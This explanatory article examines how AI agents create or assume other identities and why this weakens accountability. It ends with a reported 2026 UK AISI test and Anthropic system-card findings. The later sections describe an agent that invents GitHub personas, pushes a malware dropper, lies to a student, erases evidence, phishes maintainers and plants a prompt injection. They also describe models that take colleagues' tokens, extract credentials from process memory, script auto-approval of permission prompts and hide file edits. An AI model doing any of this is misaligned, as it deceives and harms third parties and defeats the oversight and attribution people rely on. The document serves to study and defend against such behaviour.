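# Preventing AI agents from creating or assuming other identities

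## What impersonation by an AI agent is, and why it undermines accountability

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, a terminal or email to act over many steps, often with nobody watching each one. Suppose a woman asks her agent to sort out a late delivery, and the agent writes to the supplier from her email account. The supplier sees her name and address on the message and cannot tell whether she typed it, approved a draft, or has no idea it exists. If the message cancels an order she wanted to keep, the supplier will reasonably hold her to the cancellation, and the mail provider's records will show that the message came from her account.

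The agent has impersonated her, even though it stole nothing and she gave it the account. Impersonation means acting so that others take the agent for a different party, who may be a real person, as here, or an invented one. Much of it is harmless, but it becomes a problem when something goes wrong and somebody has to find the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and should answer for it. In the delivery example, the name on the message at least leads to the right household. If the agent had written from a colleague's account, the name would lead to the wrong person, and if it had made up a purchasing manager, the name would lead to nobody.

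Commercial agents often do not identify themselves as AI. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. They found no default practice of disclosing AI status to users or third parties for 21 of the agents. Seven published stable identifiers that a website can check, and six presented themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. The annotators relied on documents and demonstrations up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI in practice. The evidence on the six is firmer because it rests on what the annotators found the agents do, rather than on a gap in the documentation.

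### Principals, credentials and permissions

In access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what, a principal is any party, human or software, that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A party can be held accountable only if the system can tell it apart from others. If five people share one login, the system treats them as one principal, and its logs can't show which of them did what.

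Authentication is checking that a party is who it claims to be. Authorization is deciding what an identified party may do. The mail provider authenticates the account's user by checking a password, and authorizes the account to send mail but not to read other people's mail. The password is a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a key, a token or a code. NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication more exactly in its *Glossary* of digital identity terms, as a process by which a claimant proves possession and control of the means of logging in to an account. The check establishes only possession, so an agent that holds the woman's password passes it just as she does, even though the check is working as its designers intended.

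A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that the holder can use it without showing that they also hold a cryptographic key. An agent that can read files or browser sessions on a computer may come across such tokens during unrelated work.

The damage a credential can do depends on its scope, the list of actions and resources it permits. Under the rule of least privilege, a party gets only the permissions its task needs. For the late delivery, that might be permission to write to one supplier about one order. The mailbox password gives the agent access to ten years of correspondence and, through password-reset emails, to most of the woman's other accounts. Organisations are often no more careful. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9 per cent of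 organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys and others let them inherit human staff's credentials. The figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but a shared key has the same defect as a shared login however common the practice is.

### Impersonation and delegation

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard for trading one access token for another. When A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is acting on B's behalf. An impersonation token identifies only B, while a delegation token typically identifies both.

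In the standard, "impersonation" does not imply wrongdoing. B may have agreed to the arrangement, and the issuer can limit the token to a few minutes or a single use. Consent is therefore separate from visibility. The agent that sent the delivery email had consent but was not visible. An agent that signs its own name and then orders things it has no permission to order is visible but lacks consent. An agent that finds a colleague's password and logs in as him has neither. Disclosed delegation requires that the agent have permission and that the recipient know an agent is writing and for whom.

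South (2025) calls for delegation to replace impersonation of users altogether in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority passed to the agent. A good design needs both, but an agent can easily have one without the other. If an agent uses a tightly limited token in the user's name, it can do little damage, but it is unclear whether the agent or the user acted. Clearly labelling the agent resolves that uncertainty, though the agent can still do a lot of damage if it has all of its user's permissions.

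### Three routes to another identity

An agent can get another identity by creating a new account, persona or software identity, or by using an account or credential that belongs to someone else, with or without the owner's permission. It can also escalate its privileges, gaining permissions that nobody granted it. An agent can do this under its own identity, but the permissions it gains often let it create new identities or use other people's. An administrator, for example, can create accounts and reset other people's passwords.

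Creating a new identity can take very little effort and require no theft or forgery. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, used a procedure that lets any client program register with a server and receive credentials immediately. South points out that when the registration page is public and requires no proof, the server accumulates clients with no link to a real developer, organisation or accountable party.

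That is also why a signature check will not catch it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for decentralised agent identities, gives a formal definition of impersonation with two conditions. In slightly simplified notation, agent X impersonates when it presents an identifier *v* with a signature σ such that

checkProof(*v*, σ) = true and entity(*v*) ≠ X.

Under this definition, impersonation requires a valid signature and an identifier that belongs to somebody else. That covers borrowing an existing identity but not minting a new one. If the agent registers a new identifier for itself and the registry correctly maps it to X, the second condition fails, and no impersonation has formally taken place. A reader who takes the new name for an independent human being is still mistaken. Stricter signature verification would not help, because the signature is genuine. Only a control at registration,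 where the new name is created, can deal with this.

### What depends on knowing who acted

NIST defines accountability as the requirement that an entity's actions be traceable uniquely to that entity, and says this supports deterrence, fault isolation, recovery and legal action, among other things. For agents, four practical functions matter most, and each route to impersonation damages them differently: tracing an act to a responsible party, withdrawing access, counting approvals as independent, and imposing sanctions or obtaining compensation.

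| Function | Minting | Borrowing | Escalating under the agent's own name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | The trail stops at an account with no known owner | The trail leads to the wrong person | Works, unless the agent can alter the logs |
| Withdrawing access | Accounts that nobody knows about stay open | Cancelling the credential locks out its owner | Works, unless the agent can restore its own access |
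| Counting approvals | One party counts as several | Fails if the account belongs to a reviewer | Works, unless the agent can change the approval rule |
| Sanction and compensation | Falls on a disposable name | Falls on the owner of the account | Can reach the operator, whose liability may be in dispute |

To trace an agent's act to its operator, an investigator reads the account name from a log, finds out who controlled the account at that moment, and identifies the operator from there. In one respect, an agent does more harm to this process by using someone else's account than by creating a new one, because the trail then ends at a real person and looks complete, whereas a trail that stops short shows the investigator that something is missing.

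An agent can undermine accountability even when it has full permission to act. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) uses the term "identity ambiguity" for cases where a service cannot distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. It describes an attack in which a deceptive page display led an agent to click on something, and the system treated the click as the user's own. A log entry like that could mean that the user clicked, that the agent clicked because the user wanted it to, or that an attacker steered the agent, and the blame differs in each case. South proposes that the credential carry separate identifiers for the person and the agent, so that the log can record who authorized the act and which running copy of the agent performed it. This would rule out the possibility that the user clicked, but it would not by itself show whether the agent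 was following the user's wishes or an attacker's, because it presents the same two identifiers in both cases.

The kind of identity in the record also matters. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority granted by a human or organisation. A record can specify the first three precisely without identifying the operator. Thousands of processes may run the same configuration at once for different people, so knowing the model's name narrows the search very little.

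To withdraw access, an administrator has to name the principal, cancel its credentials and get every service that accepted them to stop. The last step is hard even when the agent uses its own identity. South describes revocation as largely unsolved where an agent has passed restricted tokens on to further agents, because there may be no immediate way to tell the services at the end of the chain. The same white paper distinguishes revoking a credential from removing the identity itself. If the identity keeps its registrations and trust relationships, the agent can use it to regain access. When an agent has created a new identity, the administrator fails at the first step, because the name to cancel is not on any list.

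Sanctions work only on someone with something to lose, such as money, a job or a reputation. An agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so a fine or a claim for damages has to fall on its operator. Closing an account the agent created costs the operator only what a new registration costs, which may be nothing, and an operator who expects this has little reason to supervise closely. In cases of escalation, the operator may be well known and still argue that the agent went beyond what it was permitted to do. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026. They also read the EU's AI Act as leaving open who is responsible when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate, so a claimant who identifies the right defendant may still lose.

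### Two reviewers, or one reviewer with two accounts

The damage from impersonation is easiest to measure where a process relies on counting approvals. Software projects commonly take in changes through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer must accept or refuse, and some require approval from two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses a piece of malicious code with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about four out of 100 malicious changes get through.

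If the second reviewer is instead another account controlled by the author, it approves everything the author submits, so it misses malicious code with probability 1. The probability that a malicious change passes both reviews becomes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Twenty in 100 such changes now get through, five times as many as before, and the project's records still show two approvals for each.

The 0.2 is only an illustration, but the same reasoning applies to any value. If a project requires *k* approvals and the author controls *m* of them, malicious code passes with probability 0.2 to the power *k* − *m*. Requiring a third approval lowers the probability to 0.008 if the author controls none of the reviewers. It doesn't stop an author who can create a third account as easily as the second, because the probability is 1 when *m* equals *k*. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party controls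 many identities that others count as separate. A British government test found invented developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of this reviewing takes place.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns users who have asked Copilot, the company's coding agent, for a pull request that their own approval will not count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve it. In effect, the rule treats the agent and the person who set it to work as one party, which is sensible because that person wanted the change. The rule fails if the person or the agent has a second account that nobody has connected with the first, because an approval from that account will count.

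Accurate names do not guarantee independent reviews either. Two reviewers that run on the same model may overlook the same things. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ, which is 0.12 at ρ = 0.5 and returns to the single-reviewer rate of 0.2 at ρ = 1. This is becoming a practical concern. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own agent, and GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, off by default, that counts a Copilot approval towards the required number. If a project let that approval count on code that Copilot had written, every name in the record would be accurate, but the second approval might still add little. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they indexed depend on three families of models, so reviewers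 from different companies may share blind spots too. Counting approvals therefore requires separate identities, but one also has to ask which models the reviewers run on.

### Limits that attach to a name

People who deploy agents limit them with spending caps, lists of permitted sites, alarms for unusual activity, and ways of switching off their access. Many of these controls are tied to an identity. For example, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* formally defines authorization so that agent X may use a permission *p* for a user at time *t* only if the user owns X, the user has delegated *p* to X for a period that includes *t*, and nobody has revoked that delegation. These conditions all refer to X, so when the agent acts as Y, the service checks the entries for Y instead, and revoking X's delegation does not affect the result.

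Because revocation is slow, South suggests credentials that permit a fixed number of operations, so that the possible damage has a known maximum. But an agent that obtains *n* credentials with a limit of 50 operations each can perform 50*n* operations, and an agent that can register for new credentials at will has no limit. Spending caps fail in the same way. An agent can also avoid setting off an alarm for accounts that send 1,000 messages a day by sending 900 from each of ten accounts.

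Impersonation makes an agent harder to contain, as well as making it harder to assign blame. An agent that can change identity is subject to the limits on whichever identity it is using, and the people who set those limits may not know which one that is. This can happen without hostile intent. An agent that opens a second account just to finish a job after the first reaches its quota has removed the quota as effectively as an attacker would.

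Some limits work regardless of which account an agent logs in to, such as a filter on the network connection of the machine where it runs or a cap on that machine's computing time. This makes them worth having, but whoever runs the machine controls them. A supplier, bank or software project that deals with the agent can usually see only the account it uses.

### Pseudonyms and proxies

A rule against impersonation that required every agent to carry its operator's legal name and barred it from using anyone else's account would also ban a good deal of ordinary, useful conduct. Novelists and whistleblowers use pseudonyms, and secretaries write letters for other people to sign, which few recipients consider deceptive.

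A pseudonym does not necessarily destroy all four functions. NIST defines a pseudonymous identifier as meaningless but unique, so a service that relies on it can infer nothing about the person but can link that person's separate visits. The service can therefore close the account or hold its past conduct against it. If the issuer gives each person only one identifier, the service can also count approvals. Compensation is harder to obtain, unless the issuer knows who the person is and will disclose it when there is good cause. A name undermines accountability when it can't be traced to anyone and can also be replaced with no effort.

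There are also ordinary reasons for an agent to act through someone else's account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes agents as account-level proxies, which act for the account holder within the holder's permission and acquire no right of their own to enter a platform. On this view, the question is whether a person who may do something by hand may have a machine do it instead, and a blanket ban on automation can block valuable uses. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) starts from the same presumption in favour of the user but adds that developers must ensure that their agents identify themselves. Without this identification, the paper argues, a platform cannot tell an agent with a subscriber's valid login from a malicious bot, and so has no basis for treating it better.

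The same paper points out that this duty can take away a user's anonymity. If a user sends an agent to fetch something she is entitled to read anonymously, and the agent has to state whom it acts for, she loses the anonymity she would have kept by going herself. South makes the more general point that records that let an auditor follow an agent from service to service also let someone build a profile of its user. Cryptographic methods can ease this problem by letting an agent prove one claim, such as its authority to see certain medical data, without revealing anything else about its identity, but they remain difficult to fit to existing standards and regulation.

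A reasonable aim is therefore traceable authority. When an agent does something consequential, the other party should be able to check that an agent acted and that it had permission. Someone should also be able to trace the act to the operator when there is cause, but the public and even the recipient need not have that ability. The supplier with the cancelled order needed to know that an agent had written the message and that the woman had authorized it to ask about the delivery but not to cancel the order. It did not need to know much else about her.

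## Invented developers on GitHub in a British government test

In the last week of July 2026, an AI agent opened GitHub accounts for at least two invented developers. It used one to offer malicious code to a small open-source project and another to vouch for that code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, operated the agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic. Neither the project's maintainer nor the student who noticed the malware had any connection with the test.

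Few cases of impersonation by an agent have this much evidence. AISI had the transcripts, including the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. Reuters, whose story appears in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, checked the public side of the exchange against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

### 122 runs on two simulated networks

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, one already in use and one new. A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent tries to break into computers. The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data called the "flag". AISI tested seven models on the two ranges, in 122 runs in total.

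AISI ran the agents inside virtual machines to isolate them from its other systems, but left their internet connection open because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would also have had internet access. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. AISI describes both choices as common practice in such tests and says nobody can buy the models in that configuration.

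In ten of the runs, AISI found agents taking a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs, and the other six models did so in one of 79 runs. The 21 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often a fresh run of Mythos 5 would misbehave. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and used what earlier ones had left on GitHub, so the runs were not independent.

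### How the agent picked a stranger's project

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that the instructions mistakenly told the model that the intended route to the flag was off limits. This made the challenge very difficult, perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules. After its permitted attempts failed, the model noticed that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub, so it searched GitHub for the project from which that machine might be downloading software.

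The agent settled on myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, one clue that led it there was the developer's email address, which used a domain the agent had already seen in the test network's DNS cache, a record of the internet names that machines on the network had looked up. The agent concluded that getting malware into myNetwork, or into myPhotos, another project by the same developer, would give it control of the machine it was after.

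The conclusion was wrong, because the developer had nothing to do with the range. The plan was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target installs from someone else. Such an attack also affects everyone else who installs the software, so a mistake about one machine could have harmed people the agent had never considered.

### Two accounts in one argument

The agent needed a GitHub account to propose a change to myNetwork. It got past the sign-up checks, registered as miraholt31, and submitted a pull request containing a hidden dropper, a small program that installs further malware. The whole attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

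Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the pull request by chance. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships that summer, and he was looking for projects to contribute to, hoping to strengthen his GitHub profile. He posted a warning on the project's page that the change contained a hidden malware dropper.

The agent, posting as miraholt31, replied that the code was harmless and kept pressing the maintainer to accept it. It also changed the code and claimed that the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing. The Record reports that it then rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. Anyone who opened the pull request after that would have seen a student's complaint about code that was no longer there.

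A second account, lbrandt-dev, then joined the discussion, making this a small-scale Sybil attack. A Ukrainian summary of the Reuters story, *Не думав, що ШІ здатен брехати розробникам* (2026), gives the persona's name as Lena Brandt, supposedly a German engineer. "Brandt" claimed to use myNetwork, to have reviewed the code independently, and to think the update would be helpful. According to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, reported by The Record, the agent timed its endorsements to look like independent feedback.

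Nothing suggests that lbrandt-dev had the power to approve changes to myNetwork, so the agent did not corrupt a formal count of approvals. But it did make it look as if two developers disagreed with one student. Demir, the student, told Reuters that he began to doubt his own analysis after reading the replies from both accounts. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help him evaluate it, and reached the same conclusion. The maintainer then confirmed that the pull request contained a malicious dropper and closed it.

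Demir had thought his opponents were people. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," NDTV quoted him as saying. An AI model had posed as a person in an earlier test. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had told a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, that it was a person with impaired vision who needed help with a captcha. GPT-4 gave a single false answer to a worker's question, whereas the agent in July 2026 kept posing as two invented people in a public argument and changed the evidence when somebody challenged it.

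### Emails, planted instructions and shared accounts

SC Media reports that, while the argument went on in public, the agent also sent targeted, deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads. It was trying to get their GitHub credentials so that it could merge the pull request itself.

If the maintainer had opened the download and lost his or her credentials, the agent could have used the maintainer's account to accept its own code. It would then have gone from creating identities to using a real person's. GitHub's records would have shown an outside contribution and an ordinary approval by the person entitled to give it, so it would have been much harder to work out what had happened. An agent that creates new accounts may also try to take over existing ones, as this one did, because a new account has no permissions in anybody else's project.

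In a third approach, the agent tried to manipulate Claude Code, a coding agent that the maintainer used. It posted an issue, which is a public report of a bug or a request, on myPhotos and hid a prompt injection in it. A prompt injection is text written so that an AI system reading it will take it as an instruction. Security researchers call a program in Claude Code's position a confused deputy, because it has legitimate authority and an outsider leads it to use that authority on the outsider's behalf. If the injection had worked, the maintainer's own assistant would have made the changes with the maintainer's permissions. Demir also found the injection while investigating the pull request.

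An agent in another run left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. According to AISI, agents in later runs found these and used them, and Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* specifies that they included account credentials. Unlike in the myNetwork thread, where one agent used two names, several agents here shared one, so GitHub's logs could not show which of them had acted. Ending the run that created an account would also not have stopped other agents from using it.

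GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas under its policies on deceptive behaviour and hacking. It also worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left on the site and to notify the users the agent had dealt with. Suspending an account does not prevent an agent from adopting another identity, and AISI found that this agent had already considered doing so to continue after its pull request was challenged.

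### Whether the agent took its targets for real people

The agent was in a simulated network and had a simulated target, so it may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise too. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas". If it really made that mistake, the incident would mainly be evidence that the agent was confused about where the test ended, and the remedy would be clearer information.

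In August AISI called the evidence mixed and would not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Two investigations followed on 23 October. AISI's own, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested the explanation directly by giving the model better information.

When the transcript of a long task outgrows what a model can process at once, the system routinely replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious pull request, adding as many as 16 statements which indicated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. With each edited version, they either let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns, while another program invented the responses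 so that nothing reached the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5's answers changed, and with about four edits it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior didn't change, and it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

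The warnings that the targets were real come from the replays, although some press accounts give the impression that the agent was told this in July and carried on regardless. The replay results are still hard to explain as an honest mistake, because a model that was merely misinformed should stop attacking at about the point where it starts giving the right answer. However, the edits sat alongside what the agent had written earlier, and Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that the summary contradicted itself. A consistent summary might have had more effect.

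The investigation also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for a coding assistant. Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers compiled 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted them in the answers of several models. Mythos 5 used them most, always to support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without new evidence to justify this.

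Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches its conclusions because they would let it finish the task acceptably. The one-sidedness of its errors doesn't establish this on its own, because a model that has met many staged exercises might expect everything in a capture-the-flag challenge to be staged, and its errors would then be one-sided without any motive. This alternative doesn't explain as well the replays in which Mythos 5 answered a question correctly but acted against its answer. The researchers acknowledge that they lack the training information needed to settle the cause, and that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect what drives its behaviour.

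Across the models whose replays included attacks, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In one such run, Mythos 5 considered planting an instruction in a thread where another user was active. It told itself to be careful, then reasoned that the situation was "presumably staged", though it noted that the other user was real.

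Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine runs in 43. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. Anthropic calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment", and the finding carries some weight because the company is criticising its own product. Still, the two analyses come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. AISI has been sharing the transcripts for outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents.

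### What AISI's explanations account for

AISI gives several reasons for what happened: the agent pursued its goal persistently, the task was hard and sometimes misconfigured, nobody had told the agent to keep away from outsiders, the agent had open internet access, and no monitoring was designed to watch the evaluation live.

The misconfigured prompt is the most natural explanation. If the permitted route appears closed, an agent has a reason to look for others, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But in some of the runs that went wrong, the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt was not necessary for the misconduct. It may still have made misconduct more likely, but measuring that would require the rates of misconduct under the correct and faulty prompts, and AISI's summary of the incident gives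 neither.

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Each scenario named an in-scope target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how far each model went towards attacking an outsider, through stages that included creating a fake identity and delivering malicious code. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 per cent or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

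These results make it difficult to attribute what happened in July to one badly written prompt. They are weaker evidence about the effect of difficulty, since every scenario began with failure. The low rates for newer Anthropic models also don't show that the problem is solved. Those models were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended and respect their limits), and a model that suspects this may behave better as a result. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion in only 2 per cent of samples. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain for a different reason, which is that in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

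The lack of an explicit prohibition seems to have mattered a good deal. In the replays, the section headed DO NOT ATTACK cut the attack rate from 100 to 12 per cent. With only 25 samples, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 31 per cent, so the instruction clearly helped but was not enough. The same rule might work better in the original prompt, where operators usually put such instructions. AISI says it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed an explicit prohibition. It was reasonable to think earlier models didn't, but an operator can't list every kind of person an agent should not deceive.

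The lack of live monitoring helps to explain why the activity could continue from 25 to 28 July, but not why an agent invented Lena Brandt. The other models had the same open connection and disabled filters, and with one exception they left outsiders alone. Although the runs were not independent, the most likely explanation is that AISI's set-up made the attack possible and something particular to Mythos 5 made it happen so often.

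### Which controls worked

The most important technical control was ordinary least privilege. The miraholt31 account could propose a change to myNetwork but could not accept it, so the agent had to either persuade the maintainer or steal the maintainer's access. It tried both, and the attempts gave people time to notice.

The outcome then depended mostly on the people who did notice. AISI's first write-up credits a human reviewer with catching the pull request and mentions a member of the public who opened the code in isolation. Reuters' reconstruction gives that member of the public, Demir, a more central role, because he raised the alarm and stood by it when two accounts disputed it. Nobody can know whether the maintainer would have found the dropper alone. Demir had no role in the project and might have been looking at a different one that day. AISI says that in several cases the margin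 between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

GitHub's sign-up checks failed to keep out either persona, but such checks can stop an agent. In one of the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 abandoned its plan after it couldn't get an email account or pass the captcha to open a GitHub account. The researchers chose that excerpt for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But when Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles like these, whereas Opus 5 and several other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The difficulty of registration matters a great deal for an agent that stops only when it meets an obstacle. A check that an account belongs to a distinct person would be most relevant to the second persona,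 which was useful only because it seemed to be someone else.

The virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems. This did not protect myNetwork, because the agent reached GitHub through a connection that AISI had left open on purpose. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then, the agent had been arguing with strangers, emailing them and revising its record.

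AISI has since promised finer controls on network access, monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Internet access now needs a specific justification, and Anthropic says it is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) reports extensive work on sandboxing and monitoring, and says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

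Järviniemi and colleagues point out that motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on a model's account of itself. In Anthropic's own incident, Mythos 5 opened an account on the Python package registry PyPI. The company's monitor would probably have missed this behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. An alarm that goes off whenever an agent registers an account on an outside service would avoid this problem, since it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons.

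All of these remedies depend on the operator, so they do not protect a maintainer who receives a pull request from an agent whose operator has not used them. Nobody on GitHub traced miraholt31 to a British government laboratory. AISI found the connection in its own transcripts, told GitHub, and contacted Demir, who until then thought he had caught a human hacker.

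## Accounts and credentials taken to finish a task: Anthropic's reports

AISI had told its agent to break into a computer, but Anthropic's documents from 2026 show that agents doing ordinary work also sometimes take other people's credentials to finish it. With each model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on how the model behaved in testing. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes acquired authentication tokens irresponsibly when staff tried it on their everyday work.

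One employee asked the agent to open a pull request on GitHub, but it couldn't because it wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a personal access token that somebody had misplaced there, and used it, knowing that the token belonged to a different user. It could have asked the employee to log in instead.

Whoever uses a personal access token acts as the account that created it, so GitHub would ordinarily attribute the pull request to the token's owner. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to frame a colleague, but the wrong name could still have undermined the review. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, but with a colleague's name on this one, the employee who had asked for it could have approved it as somebody else's work. The colleague, who knew nothing about it, would have been unable to approve it.

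In a second case, the agent needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool to do it. It found a Slack token on the computer where it was running and used it to post a question to a bot in a public channel from its user's account. The user had deliberately given the agent broad permissions on that machine, so it is debatable whether the agent had consent. Even so, colleagues reading the channel saw a message that appeared to come from the user, who had not written it.

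Anthropic also mentions unauthorised emails, but its concrete example comes from staged tests of computer use. The testers made tasks impossible, for example by asking the model to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the missing email itself, with invented information, and sent it. It did this kind of thing even when its standing instructions discouraged it, although better instructions did help in coding work. In the same tests, the model could also take blatant shortcuts, such as using available credentials to get past a login page. Opus 4.6 did so slightly less often than its predecessor, so a tester who saw only that result would have expected less trouble with tokens than the staff had.

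The office cases can't be used to calculate a rate. Staff contributed hundreds of observations of all kinds, and an automated monitor that covered about a tenth of the model's actions in Claude Code found occasional further instances. The advantage of the office cases over AISI's evidence is that nobody staged the situation or asked for an attack. The agent lacked a login or a tool and found one that belonged to a person.

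### Credentials that staff had held back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, to a limited group of users. Earlier versions used inside the company obtained credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's API that staff had intentionally not made available. According to Anthropic, the model got them by inspecting the memory of running programs. It occasionally made such attempts after Claude Code had explicitly warned it against workarounds.

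The credentials were "not made available" only in the sense that nobody had given them to the agent. Other programs on the same machine were using them, and the agent had enough access to look inside those programs. An operator who wants to withhold a credential therefore has to check what the agent can read as well as what it has been given.

In one episode, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and push a signed commit, which is a saved code change with a cryptographic signature that ties it to the holder of a key. The agent correctly reported that it lacked the credentials to sign. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched the file system for tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it. If it had obtained a signing key this way, the signature would have passed every check even though the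 key's holder had not agreed to it.

The user's reply did not authorise a search through memory, although it could push an agent to try harder. Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity during the episode and found patterns associated with security risks and data leaks. This suggests that the model represented the search as risky, but the researchers did not find clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong.

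Another earlier version faked its user's approval. After a block stopped it from launching a second agent with the permission checks switched off, it launched one with the ordinary checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key at every prompt, where a person was supposed to decide. The second agent's record would have shown approvals that no person had given. In a further case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit and made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history, which also removed the usual means of tracing an escalation.

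Anthropic puts attempts to get round restrictions, including searches for missing Slack or GitHub credentials, at less than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses by the model) in the internal use it monitored. Clear cover-ups appeared in under one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At the first rate, a company whose agents produce a million completions a day could see up to 100 attempts daily. Attempts were most common when the model lacked the access its task required or when a fault had blocked its normal route, so an agent in that position is much more likely to make one than the overall rate would imply.

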